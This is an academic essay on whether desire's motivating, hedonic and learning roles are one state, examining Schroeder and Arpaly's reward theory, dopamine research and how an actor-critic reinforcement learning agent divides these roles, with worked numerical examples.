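# Motivation, pleasure and learning as separable roles of desire in reinforcement learning agents

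## The three roles of desire and the parts of a reinforcement learning agent

A desire is the state of mind a person is in when she wants something. Philosophers usually pick out desires by their effects, but they disagree about which of those effects, if any, a state must have to count as a desire. Part of the dispute now involves reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical feedback. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, alone in 2004 and with Nomy Arpaly in 2014, identified desires with states of the brain system that learns in roughly this way. Engineers build reinforcement learning agents out of distinct parts, so one can ask which part, if any, would be the desire.

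The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup, and if she cannot have one right away, she will still feel an urge to get it. This is the motivating role of her desire, which inclines her to act to get what she wants. She also finds the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, and the cup will please her when it comes. This is the hedonic role, and it depends on how things seem to her. If her mug holds coffee that she takes for tea, she will enjoy the sight of it until she takes a sip.

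Now suppose that on her way to work Nora took an unfamiliar street and came across a shop with good tea. On later mornings she will be a little more likely to take that street, even if she hasn't reasoned about it, because getting the tea reinforced the behaviour that led to it. In its learning role, Nora's desire makes tea count as a reward for her. Someone indifferent to tea could take the same street and drink the same tea without this reinforcement.

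The learning role is the least familiar of the three, but the title of Schroeder's 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, gives it equal standing with the other two. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and "reward" mainly means, as in experimental psychology, a cause of reinforcement. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's everyday example of this kind of learning, which is what people mean when they say that a pupil "learned to speak more in class".

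### Four families of theory

Most theories of desire define it by one of its typical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes each in a sentence, using *p* for the desired state of affairs. On the action-based theory, the most widely held, to desire *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring about *p*. The condition about belief excludes mere tics, since a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter without desiring to. On the pleasure-based theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. On the learning-based theory, to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. On holistic theories, to desire *p* is to have enough of the typical features of desire, none of which is essential. Other philosophers tie desire to seeing something as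 good, or to having one's attention drawn to the reasons for it.

If one feature is the essence of desire, then a creature with only that feature has desires. On the learning-based theory, an organism could therefore desire sunny days without being inclined to bring them about or feeling better when the sun came out. Arpaly and Schroeder accept this consequence. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire*, they treat neither motivation nor feeling as essential, on the grounds that a single brain system causes both and also does the learning.

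Holistic theories come in two forms. A functionalist holds that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual causal roles, so it makes sense to look for that state inside the creature. An interpretationist holds that desires belong to the whole organism, because its behaviour makes it reasonable to interpret it as having them. On this view, taking an agent apart to find the desire is probably a mistake.

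### Kinds of desire

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A father can intrinsically want his child to do well even if he also wants it because he would otherwise lose sleep. An instrumental desire, in the usual sense, is a desire for something merely as a means, as when Nora wants tea only to stay awake through a meeting. But suppose Nora wants to try new teas for its own sake, and she finds a tea she has never had. Philosophers call her desire to drink it a realizer desire, because drinking it would be trying a new tea rather than a means to trying one. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires. They regard instrumental and realizer desires as products of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs.

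The other distinction, between standing and occurrent desires, concerns when a desire is active. A man may want new skates for two or three months before he buys a pair, and for most of that time the desire has no effect. It is then a standing desire, which a person can keep even while asleep or under anaesthetic. An occurrent desire is active now, though the person may not act on it. For example, someone who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay there. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and treat standing ones as dispositions to generate them. But standing desires seem to help explain things such as what a person notices. A new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter catches Nora's eye because she wanted all along to know what tea there was.

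Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire is primarily about standing desires. In Schroeder's account, to desire something is to be organised so that representing it as being the case contributes to a positive learning signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch. The representation flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is still there when the light is off. Anything that plays the role of a standing desire in a machine must therefore persist while inactive, and some of the quantities in a reinforcement learning agent last for only a single step.

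### The parts of an actor-critic agent

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state of its environment and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number that scores the result. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, traces the simplest reinforcement learning methods back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", the principle that a satisfactory outcome strengthens the tendency to do whatever came before it. The score doesn't indicate which action would have been correct, so the agent has to try different actions and compare the results.

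Tan illustrates the set-up in *Can machines have desires?* with a standard exercise. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a straight track. The agent moves the cart forwards or backwards to keep the pole from falling for as long as possible. An actor-critic agent has one component that selects the moves and another that estimates how well things are going.

The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after a step, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns it. For the cart, a designer might choose a rule that gives one point for each step on which the pole is still up. Animals have no such designer. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, discusses what two cognitive scientists have named the paradox of reward. An animal receives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its own nervous system must somehow determine what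 these are worth. Barto accordingly puts the rule inside the animal, as a "fixed critic" that scores sensory input by a standard wired in by evolution, whereas in textbook descriptions of artificial agents the reward comes from the environment. Whether the reward function is part of the agent therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. This matters if the reward function is a candidate for being the desire.

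The *value function*, written V, is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. In Haas's example of how value differs from reward, drinking coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. The contrast resembles the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises a common practice in research on teaching human values to machines, which is to model a person as a reinforcement learning agent and enter everything she values as her reward function. A person values much of what she does because of what it leads to, and such a model leaves out that reason.

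The *critic* is the part of the agent that stores and updates the value function. Barto calls it the "adaptive critic" to distinguish it from the fixed critic.

The *policy*, written π, governs what the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For example, when the pole leans forward, a policy might give a high probability to moving the cart forward and a low one to moving it back. The part of the agent that holds the policy is the *actor*. The actor and the critic are both inside the animal, and Barto warns against identifying the actor with the whole animal and the critic with an outside observer. An animal probably contains many such pairs, and only some of their actors control overt movement.

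The *prediction error*, written δ (delta), connects the two halves of the agent:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent was in before its latest action, s′ (read "s prime") is the state it is in afterwards, and r is the reward for that step. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates for the earlier and later states. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a fixed number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later reward count for less than reward now. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, while distant reward counts almost in full when γ is close to 1.

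The first two terms together, r + γV(s′), are a new estimate of the earlier state's value, made one step later with one more piece of evidence. Subtracting the original estimate, V(s), gives the error, δ. Haas borrows a comparison with weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast for Saturday is a 90 per cent chance of rain and Tuesday's is 60 per cent, a forecaster can conclude that Monday's figure was too high without waiting for Saturday. A positive δ means that things have gone better than the critic predicted, and a negative δ means that they have gone worse. The agent uses δ both to correct the critic's estimate and to make the actor more or less likely to repeat its last action.

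Reward and prediction error can differ. Suppose an agent earns reward only by drinking tea, and it finds a kettle already boiled. It has received no reward, but the prediction error δ is positive because V(s′) is higher than the critic had predicted. When the agent drinks tea that the critic had fully predicted, r is high and δ is zero. A theory that explains desire in terms of reward and learning therefore has to distinguish reward from prediction error, which drives learning.

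### Where the desire might be

Even if desire is a matter of reward, the fact that reinforcement learning agents receive "reward" does not settle whether they have desires, because the word has two senses. Engineers use it for a number, while the theory of desire uses it for a relation between a state of affairs and a learner. Tea is a reward for Nora because of what representing it does to her learning, and it may not be one for her neighbour. On the reward theory, to desire *p* intrinsically is to *constitute p as a reward*, which means being organised so that this relation holds. If an engineer switches off an agent's learning but leaves the reward function running, the function still produces numbers, but they reinforce nothing. Tan, who goes on to defend desires in machines, grants at the outset that engineers may be using the word loosely and accepts the need to show that their sense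 matches the ordinary one.

In Nora, a single state seems to move her to act, please her when she gets her tea, and teach her where to find it. In an actor-critic agent, the actor selects actions, while the reward function and the critic supply the learning signal. No part of the design is meant to feel pleasure, and Barto points out that the feedback "need not involve pleasure or pain".

People have located desires or preferences in different parts of reinforcement learning agents. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the critic. One commenter replied that heroin would set off a very strong response in the commenter's own reward system, but that it would be wrong to call this a preference for heroin, since the combined system of actor and critic neither acts nor plans to get any. Another post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, likens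 an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its surroundings to an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that manipulates them, so that part of the algorithm acts on the desires from outside. Haas favours a theory on which either reward or expected value can count as desire, partly because it can then cover instrumental desires too.

If different parts of an agent play the roles that come together in Nora, one of those parts may be the desire and the others things that usually accompany it. Or several parts may together make up the desire, as a holistic functionalist could hold. The agent may also have no desire at all, only components that each do something a desire would do.

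## The argument that one state plays all three roles

Schroeder built his theory on Fred Dretske's 1988 proposal that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs can drive its reward-based learning. A thirsty rat, for example, will learn to press a lever that delivers water, while a rat that isn't thirsty will learn little from the same water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske did not offer a complete theory of desire. His proposal is compatible with the view that a desire is fundamentally an inclination to act that also determines what reinforces behavior. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder rejects that view and argues that a desire is the state that determines what reinforces behavior, and that everything else about it is an effect.

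### The definition

According to Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*, to have an intrinsic desire regarding some state of affairs P is to constitute P as a reward. Schroeder's earlier wording, which Tan quotes, adds that the creature does this by using its capacity to represent that P. The account treats aversions the same way, with a punishment system running in parallel to the reward system.

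This formula rests on several definitions, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* sets out. A signal in the brain is a reward signal if it follows the rules that reinforcement learning theory gives for a signal that drives learning. A state of affairs is a reward for a creature if representing it tends to contribute to such a signal. The representation is an intrinsic desire if it can keep contributing independently of its association with anything else. This last condition separates Nora's desire for tea from her response to the sound of the kettle. If the kettle stopped leading to tea, its sound would eventually stop affecting her learning, but tea would not need to lead to anything else to keep affecting it.

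The definition uses the words "tends to contribute" because a reward need not produce a signal every time. The signal also depends on what the creature expected, and Pober disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about whether desires correspond to the reward received or the reward expected.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the definition with Juan, an inexperienced dancer who sees his partner approach and steps back to match her. She smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward for him, and he desired it in some sense. The underlying intrinsic desire is probably for something the smile signifies, such as her approval, though Juan need not have noticed any of this.

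The definition doesn't mention acting, enjoying or paying attention. It also doesn't match how people acquire the concept, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody learns what a desire is by being taught about reward-based learning. The case for the definition therefore has to rest on something other than the ordinary meaning of "desire".

### The common-cause argument

Schroeder's main argument, which he and Arpaly later repeated, can be put in four steps:

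1. Desires are whatever states cause the actions, feelings and thoughts that we ordinarily attribute to desire.
2. In human beings one system causes all of these, namely the reward system, whose cells release the chemical dopamine.
3. What this system does by its nature is produce a learning signal.
4. So to desire something is to have it count towards that signal. Motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire and no part of what it is.

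The argument is modelled on the discovery that water is H2O. People picked out water by its being clear, drinkable and found in rivers. Chemists then found the one substance that had these features and explained them by its composition. That composition is what makes something water, so being clear and drinkable is neither necessary nor sufficient. Learning enters the argument only in the third step, as the counterpart of chemical composition, and is not among the familiar effects in the first.

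### Desire as a natural kind

The first premise is that desire is a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature that explains their familiar effects. Arpaly and Schroeder require only that scientists find the kind useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. Tan supports the premise with the example of a baseball player who hits a home run, feels exhilarated, goes on practising her swing, and perhaps retains a sense of how her body moved. The obvious explanation for all of this is that she wanted to hit a home run, and it would be strange if three unrelated states were responsible.

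A functionalist can agree with nearly all of that and still reject the conclusion. Functionalists hold that having these effects is what makes a state a desire, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the effects merely help us find the state, whose nature may turn out to be something else. On their view, desires need not be, in the words that Pober quotes, "constituted by any of their most familiar effects". Pober prefers the functionalist picture and points out that the reward theory is compatible with either. The choice matters a great deal for the fourth step, because on the functionalist reading the neuroscience identifies which brain system happens to play the role of desire in human beings, and motivation and pleasure stay in the definition.

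The method also carries a risk, which Pober illustrates with jade. People took jade for one mineral, but it turned out to be two. When a supposed natural kind divides this way, philosophers who favour the method drop the term from scientific explanation. The philosopher Paul Griffiths drew that conclusion about emotion because he thought fear and anger depend on quite different mechanisms from the "higher" emotions. If our actions and our feelings had separate causes, the same reasoning would count against using "desire" in scientific explanation.

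*Three Faces of Desire* also gives a more direct argument. To reward a person, in the everyday sense, is to give her something she desires. Tan imagines Yuko surprising her girlfriend with tickets for a hike on the Inca trail, when the girlfriend secretly dreads the heat. Yuko has failed to reward her. So if reinforcement learning theory reveals the nature of reward, it should also reveal the nature of desire. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer objects that the argument uses "reward" in two senses. An everyday reward involves desert, or at least conscious work towards a goal, while reinforcement requires no awareness. The objection seems right, because Yuko's mistake links desire only to everyday reward. A further argument is needed to link desire to reinforcement, and the common-cause argument would be one if its premises about the brain were true.

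### Whether one system causes all the effects

The reward system centres on two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, whose cells send dopamine to much of the brain. Tan sets out the evidence that the reward system causes voluntary action. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select movements, receives information from the reward system and from areas responsible for perception and thought. It sends output to the areas that control movement. Parkinson's disease kills the dopamine cells, and in the most extreme cases the patient cannot move voluntarily. Believing that it would be best to move does not restore this ability. Tics, which are not fully voluntary, can bypass the reward system.

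The evidence for the pleasure role comes largely from drugs. Cocaine, ecstasy and many other drugs that cause pleasure act at least partly through the reward system, and direct electrical stimulation of the system can also cause pleasure.

A different reviewer, writing about *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepts the evidence about action and adds that rats genetically engineered to lack a working dopamine system will starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. But the reviewer points out that this evidence concerns how desires turn into action. All desires might need the dopamine system to take effect without all of them being located in it, just as a power cut stops every machine in a factory even though the machines are not part of the power supply. Some desires might come from judgements about what would be best and depend on the dopamine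 system only to produce action. The reviewer suspects that these are the desires that recruit self-control when a person resists a craving.

The comparison with a power supply is slightly unfair to Schroeder, because a power supply delivers the same current whatever the machine is for. Dopamine cells respond selectively, for example with a burst of activity when a hungry animal receives a treat. But on Schroeder's model, this selectivity comes from representations in the cortex and the hypothalamus that send signals to the dopamine cells, and he counts those representations as the desires. His opponent can therefore agree that the representations matter but deny that everything able to send such signals is one kind of thing. Evidence about what happens when dopamine is missing cannot settle whether it is.

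The reward system can be a normal cause of pleasure, but it is not the only one. Rats with severe damage to their dopamine cells still show signs of enjoying sugar, and some drugs cause pleasure without involving the reward system. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* also doubts that the causes run in one direction, and thinks pleasure and action more likely depend on loops in which later stages feed back into earlier ones. That would make it hard to single out one part as the common cause of the others.

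### Whether the system's nature is to produce a learning signal

*Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) presents the interpretation of dopamine that Schroeder relies on. Dopamine neurons emit a reward prediction error signal like the one in reinforcement learning theory, and this signal serves learning. An experiment in which rats learned without receiving any ordinary reward provides evidence that dopamine does more than accompany learning.

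Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), in *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, implanted electrodes in the ventral tegmental areas of rats. In twenty daily two-hour sessions, seven rats heard a 9-kilohertz tone, followed within a second by a brief electrical stimulation of that area. A day after the last session, the experimenters mapped the auditory cortex, which processes sound. In the primary auditory cortex, the region tuned to tones near 9 kilohertz took up about 33 per cent of the area, compared with 23 per cent in untrained rats. The regions tuned to neighbouring frequencies had shrunk.

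The maps did not change significantly in four other rats that heard the tone without the stimulation, or in two that received the stimulation without the tone. Three more rats received drugs that block dopamine receptors before going through the full pairing, and their maps looked like those of untrained rats.

In the most telling experiment, Bao and colleagues played three rats a 4-kilohertz tone half a second before the stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone half a second after it. The region for the earlier tone grew, and the region for the later one shrank. If dopamine merely made the brain more responsive for a while, both regions should have grown. But a learning signal should strengthen the response to what came before the reward, because only earlier events could have led to it. Tan concludes that dopamine causes the sort of change that rewards cause, and stresses that such learning need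 not involve behaviour.

The groups were small, and Bao and colleagues point out that their stimulation, unlike natural dopamine activity, did not reflect an error in predicting reward. The drugs acted on the whole body, so the experiment does not show where in the brain the dopamine acted. The experimenters also did not test whether the rats heard the tone any better. Arsenault and Vanduffel (2019) partly filled that gap in *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*. They stimulated the same midbrain area in macaques while showing them images irrelevant to their task, and found perceptual learning and stronger brain responses to the images.

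These experiments are good evidence that dopamine can cause learning. But the third premise is about what the reward system does by its nature, and the same stimulation had other effects. Before the pairings, Bao and colleagues let their rats press a bar for bursts of stimulation, to find the lowest current that would keep them pressing. We can't tell from the bar-pressing alone whether the stimulation caused learning, pleasure or a desire for more.

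#### Morillo's reading: the activity is pleasure

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo used the same general method as Schroeder but reached a different conclusion. She argued in 1990 that desires cannot simply be dispositions to act, because they explain actions nontrivially. She held that episodes of pleasure are identical to the reward system's release of dopamine, and that action originates in this release together with belief. She concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder agrees that the reward system is the common cause, but disagrees about what its activity is.

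The activity of the reward system coincides with pleasure, and stimulating the system can cause pleasure. Both facts support Morillo's identification of pleasure with that activity, but they would also be expected if the activity were only one normal cause of pleasure. Rats still enjoy sugar after losing most of their dopamine cells, and some drugs give pleasure without involving the system. These findings count against Morillo's view. They also led Schroeder to say that the system is only a normal cause of pleasure, which somewhat weakens his claim that it is *the* common cause.

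#### Berridge's reading: the activity is wanting

The psychologist Kent Berridge's interpretation is a more serious challenge to the reward theory. Macmillan's textbook section *12-6 Reward* explains that he and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" from "liking". The two normally occur together, but they depend on separable systems, with dopamine serving wanting and other chemicals, including the brain's natural opioids, serving liking. Rats that lose their dopamine pathways stop eating even though they still enjoy the taste of sugar, which suggests that they have lost only the wanting.

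Pober cites Berridge's 2012 work as a challenge to the claim that these structures compute reward at all. If Berridge is right, dopamine makes things attractive to an animal and draws it towards them. An argument with the same form and first two premises as Schroeder's would then lead to the conclusion that motivation is the nature of desire and learning is one of its effects. The changes in the rats' auditory cortex do not refute this, since dopamine could have both functions.

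Schroeder claims that dopamine activity *is* a learning signal and merely *causes* action. The fact that it causes both learning and action does not support this claim over the reverse. His reason is that the activity follows the rules that reinforcement learning theory sets for a learning signal. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the match between dopamine activity and a prediction error, which is now in dispute.

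#### The dispute over prediction error

In 2005, the reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* already thought the dopamine signal was more mixed than the theory required. The signal responds to unpredicted reward and new predictions of reward, but also to novelty and uncertainty, and about 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether the signal carries value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats that were learning which events follow which. If dopamine carried the "excess" value of an outcome, the cues that came before the outcome should have acquired value, but in three experiments they did not. The rats did associate the cues with the later events, whether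 those events were rewards or other cues that had no value.

Jeong and colleagues went further in 2022 with a model called ANCCR. In this model an animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it, whereas in a prediction-error model it forecasts what will follow a cue and then corrects the forecast. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises the proposal as saying that dopamine conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error. In the model, the memory of an earlier event also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

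*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports a consequence of this last feature in mice. The amount a mouse learns from each pairing of cue and reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times as far apart, the mouse learns about ten times as much from each pairing, so it learns about as much in an hour from a few pairings as from many. Standard models predict that more pairings in the hour will teach the mouse more, because in those models each pairing adds its own increment of learning.

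The prediction-error account still has defenders, and the dispute remains unresolved. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards to weaken the link between a cue and a reward. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them, which they took as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as the same. Every announced reward would then still have followed "a cue", which would protect the original link without any forecasting.

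Pober wrote in 2024 that no one had challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward, and that the error model was safe. That may be true of the brain as a whole, but according to the ANCCR model, dopamine does not carry the error, and Schroeder identified the reward system as the dopamine system. Pober is more cautious than Schroeder and declines to name the brain structures involved until the matter is settled.

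The damage to the reward theory depends on which account of dopamine replaces the standard one. ANCCR still gives dopamine a role in learning about rewards, so Schroeder could keep his third premise and change the equations. He left the exact nature of reward to the mathematical theories of reinforcement learning, which he expected to keep developing. The finding that rats linked one valueless cue to another is harder to accommodate. If the dopamine signal helps animals learn about events that have no value to them, then contributing to the signal is not enough to make something a reward, and the theory would need another way to distinguish what an animal desires from what it merely finds informative.

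### Creatures that cannot move or feel

Critics have mostly attacked the conclusion directly, because it allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. Michael Bratman raised a version of this objection in 1990, before Schroeder's book was published. Noa Latham and Andrew Brook did so in 2006, when the journal *Dialogue* published a symposium on *Three Faces of Desire*.

Half of the consequence is easier to accept in light of the Weather Watchers, which the philosopher Galen Strawson described in 1994. These imaginary creatures cannot act, but they have rich emotional lives, feeling hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. Surely they want sunshine. Tan argues that they also constitute sunshine as a reward, and that this cannot consist in strengthening their dispositions to act, because they have none. Tan rejects the reply that they are disposed to act but unable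 to, since in that sense humans would be disposed to photosynthesise.

The Weather Watchers are good evidence against the action-based theory but much weaker evidence for the reward theory. Strawson invented them to defend a theory based on pleasure, and it is natural to credit them with desires because they feel hope and disappointment. Suppose that one Weather Watcher has these feelings, but sunshine never reinforces anything in its mind. Another feels nothing, but each appearance of the sun reinforces whatever patterns of thought came just before. Most people would probably say that the first creature desires sunshine and the second does not, but the reward theory implies the opposite.

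Arpaly and Schroeder admit that an unconscious reward response "does not sound very much like intrinsically desiring" something (quoted in Koi, *Review of In Praise of Desire*). They answer that we sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of defending such an answer. One is to deny that our prior ideas about desire limit a theory of it. The other is to say that we were committed from the start to treating desire as a natural kind, which might in principle lack its most familiar features, and so our own concept requires us to defer to what the science finds.

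The second defence is better, since we would have no reason to think that a theory that ignored all our prior ideas was about desire. But it works only if scientists have found a single kind and identified its nature. Chemists could tell people to give up their old judgements about which liquids were water because they had very strong evidence about what water is made of. The evidence that dopamine activity is by nature a learning signal is not nearly that strong, and until it is, the judgement that the hopeful Weather Watcher wants sunshine still deserves considerable weight.

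### Agents without a common cause

Tan thinks the argument applies beyond animals with dopamine. Different nervous systems could constitute things as rewards in different ways, so what matters is that something produces a learning signal, whatever it is made of. This is plausible where only the material changes. If a machine had one system that produced a learning signal and, by doing so, also motivated the machine and gave it pleasure, the common-cause argument would apply to the machine as well as it does to people.

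The argument does not extend to machines in which action, pleasure and learning lack a common cause. Its second premise is a finding about brains, and it could have been false. If the three had turned out to have separate causes in human beings, the argument would have shown at most that "desire", like "jade", names more than one thing, not that desire is the learning role. The designer of an artificial agent decides whether there is a common cause, and can give the agent separate systems for choosing actions and for learning, and none for pleasure. To extend the argument to such an agent, Tan needs the further claim that the learning signal would be the essence of desire even where it did not explain the other effects, although explaining them was the reason for picking it out in human beings.

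## How an actor-critic agent divides the work

An actor-critic agent is a machine of this kind, and how separate its parts are depends on the rules by which they change.

### The two update rules

After each step, the agent computes the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and uses it twice. The critic uses it to correct its estimate for the state that the agent has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

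The arrow means "becomes". The step size α (alpha) is a positive number, usually small, that sets how far the estimate moves.

The actor uses δ to change how likely the agent is to repeat its action. In a simple design, the actor stores a number for each action in each state, known as the action's *preference*, h. The *softmax* formula turns preferences into probabilities. With two actions, Left and Right, it is:

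π(Left) = exp(h(Left)) / (exp(h(Left)) + exp(h(Right)))

When two actions have equal preferences, the agent chooses each with probability one half. Only the difference between the preferences matters, so adding 1,000 to both doesn't change the probabilities. A preference is therefore not a prediction of how much reward an action will bring.

The actor's update rule is:

h ← h + βδ∇log π(a|s)

Here β (beta) is the actor's step size, a is the action taken, and π(a|s) is the probability the actor gave that action in state s. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number for each preference, which gives the direction of change that would raise the probability of a. With softmax, the number is 1 − π(a|s) for the action taken and −π(b|s) for any other action b. A positive δ therefore raises the preference for the action taken and lowers the others, and a negative δ does the opposite. The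 change is small if the agent already takes that action almost every time.

Barto uses a simpler rule without the gradient. It changes only the weights for the action taken and is otherwise almost identical to the critic's rule. In both versions, using δ to update the critic tends to make later errors smaller, while using the same δ to update the actor makes actions that led to positive errors more frequent. Learning stops when the critic predicts correctly and the actor has settled on the right actions.

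### One state and two actions

Suppose an agent always faces the same choice between Left, which gives a reward of 1, and Right, which gives 0. Each choice ends the episode, so there is no next state to value and δ is r − V. Both preferences and V start at 0, and both step sizes are 0.5. The agent happens to choose Left three times, and the third time, the reward is −1 instead of 1.

| Event | δ | V afterwards | Probability of Left afterwards |
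|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left pays 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Left pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Left pays −1 | −1.75 | −0.125 | 0.53 |

On the first choice, δ is 1 − 0 = 1, so V rises by 0.5. The preference for Left rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and the preference for Right falls by the same amount, so the probability of Left rises to 0.62. The second reward is the same size but has less effect because the critic had already predicted half of it.

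The third outcome produces an error of −1 − 0.75 = −1.75, larger than the loss because the critic had predicted a gain. V falls below zero, yet the agent still chooses Left slightly more often than Right. This is possible because the agent stores V and its preferences separately. V evaluates the state, not the action, and the actor doesn't use it when choosing.

### Learning before any reward arrives

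In that example, every error came from a reward. Now suppose instead that the agent stands at a fork, and one of the two paths leads to a room where it has usually received a reward of 1. The critic's estimate for the room has reached 0.9, while its estimate for the fork is still 0. The path gives no reward, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it.

When the agent takes that path and enters the room, δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. With the same step sizes as before, V for the fork rises to 0.45, and the probability of choosing that path rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Both increases happen before the agent has received any reward on this trip. When the reward arrives, δ is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the critic had predicted most of it.

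Barto calls δ the "effective reinforcement" and divides it into primary reinforcement, r, and secondary reinforcement, the change in the critic's predictions. At the entrance to the room, all of the reinforcement is secondary, so the critic drives learning by itself. Even if someone had removed the reward before this visit, entering the room would still have reinforced the agent's choice at the fork by 0.9. But once the agent found no reward, the critic would lower its estimate for the room, and after enough unrewarded visits, entering the room would no longer reinforce anything.

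The critic's estimate spreads backwards from rewards in the same way. Barto describes an animal that must perform several actions in order before it tastes food. The first time it succeeds, only the last action is reinforced. The critic then predicts food from the situation just before that action, so on the next success, reaching that situation reinforces the action that led to it. An agent that learned only from immediate reward would have nothing to reinforce its early actions.

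### Four interventions

We can find out what each part contributes by removing it, freezing it or changing its input.

First, suppose someone deletes the critic after training. The agent's behaviour stays the same, because the softmax formula contains preferences and no values. An agent that chose Left with probability 0.67 will go on doing so. The actor and critic sometimes share layers of a neural network, in which case only the layers used by the critic alone can be safely deleted. Many developers do discard the critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) takes advantage of this in training language models. The critic is given the reference answer to a mathematics problem, while the model must work without it. The critic can rely on information the model won't have because the finished model never needs the critic.

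If V stays at 0 throughout training, δ equals r, and the three outcomes in the Left/Right example take the probability of Left to 0.62, 0.71 and 0.64. The agent still learns, but usually with more noise. For example, suppose that Left gives a reward of 101 and Right gives 100, and that the agent chooses each half the time. Without V, the preference for Left rises by 50.5 times the step size when the agent chooses Left, and falls by 50 times the step size when it chooses Right. These large changes nearly cancel, leaving an average rise of 0.25 times the step size. If V is 100.5, the preference for Left rises by that same amount whichever action the agent takes.

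The average update is the same in both cases, and this is true in general. Subtracting V from the reward subtracts V times the average of ∇log π(a|s) from the actor's average update. That average is the sum of π(a|s)∇log π(a|s) over the actions, which equals the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this gradient is zero. Using the critic as a *baseline* to compare rewards with therefore makes learning steadier without changing the actor's average update.

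However, holding V at 0 does more damage at the fork. Entering the room would then produce a δ of zero, so an agent that learned only from one-step errors would never learn which path to take. To learn that, it would have to wait for the total reward that followed its choice. That works, but the choice then gets credit or blame for everything that happened later, including luck and later mistakes.

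If the actor is frozen while the critic keeps learning, the agent's value estimates can change but its policy cannot. If the agent keeps choosing Left with probability 0.67, V will fluctuate around 0.67, the average reward under that policy. If the reward for Left rises to 2, V will move towards 1.34, but the agent will not choose Left any more often. Engineers sometimes freeze the actor deliberately. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that operates iPhone apps, whose critic trained alone for the first 15 steps so that large errors in an untrained critic would not dominate the actor's updates. Whether an agent with a frozen actor could still have desires is a question for the philosophical theories.

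If the reward for Left is reversed after the first two rows of the table, so that Left gives a reward of −1 and Right still gives 0, the agent's next choice is still Left with probability 0.67, because the actor has no access to the reward function. If the agent chooses Left, that probability falls to 0.53, and a second reward of −1 lowers it to 0.42. If it tries Right first, however, the reward is 0 and the critic predicts 0.75, so δ is −0.75 and the probability of Left rises to 0.77, even though Left is now the worse action. The same update lowers V to 0.375, so further experience will correct the mistake. If learning were off, the reversal would never affect the agent's behaviour.

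### How the parts share the learning role

In this design, the reward function, the critic and the prediction error share the learning role. The reward function provides the standard, since if every reward were zero and V started at 0, every error would be zero too. The critic lets the actor learn from choices made long before a reward arrives, and determines how much of that reward counts as unexpected. The prediction error changes the actor, but it lasts for one step and is computed entirely from the reward and the critic's estimates.

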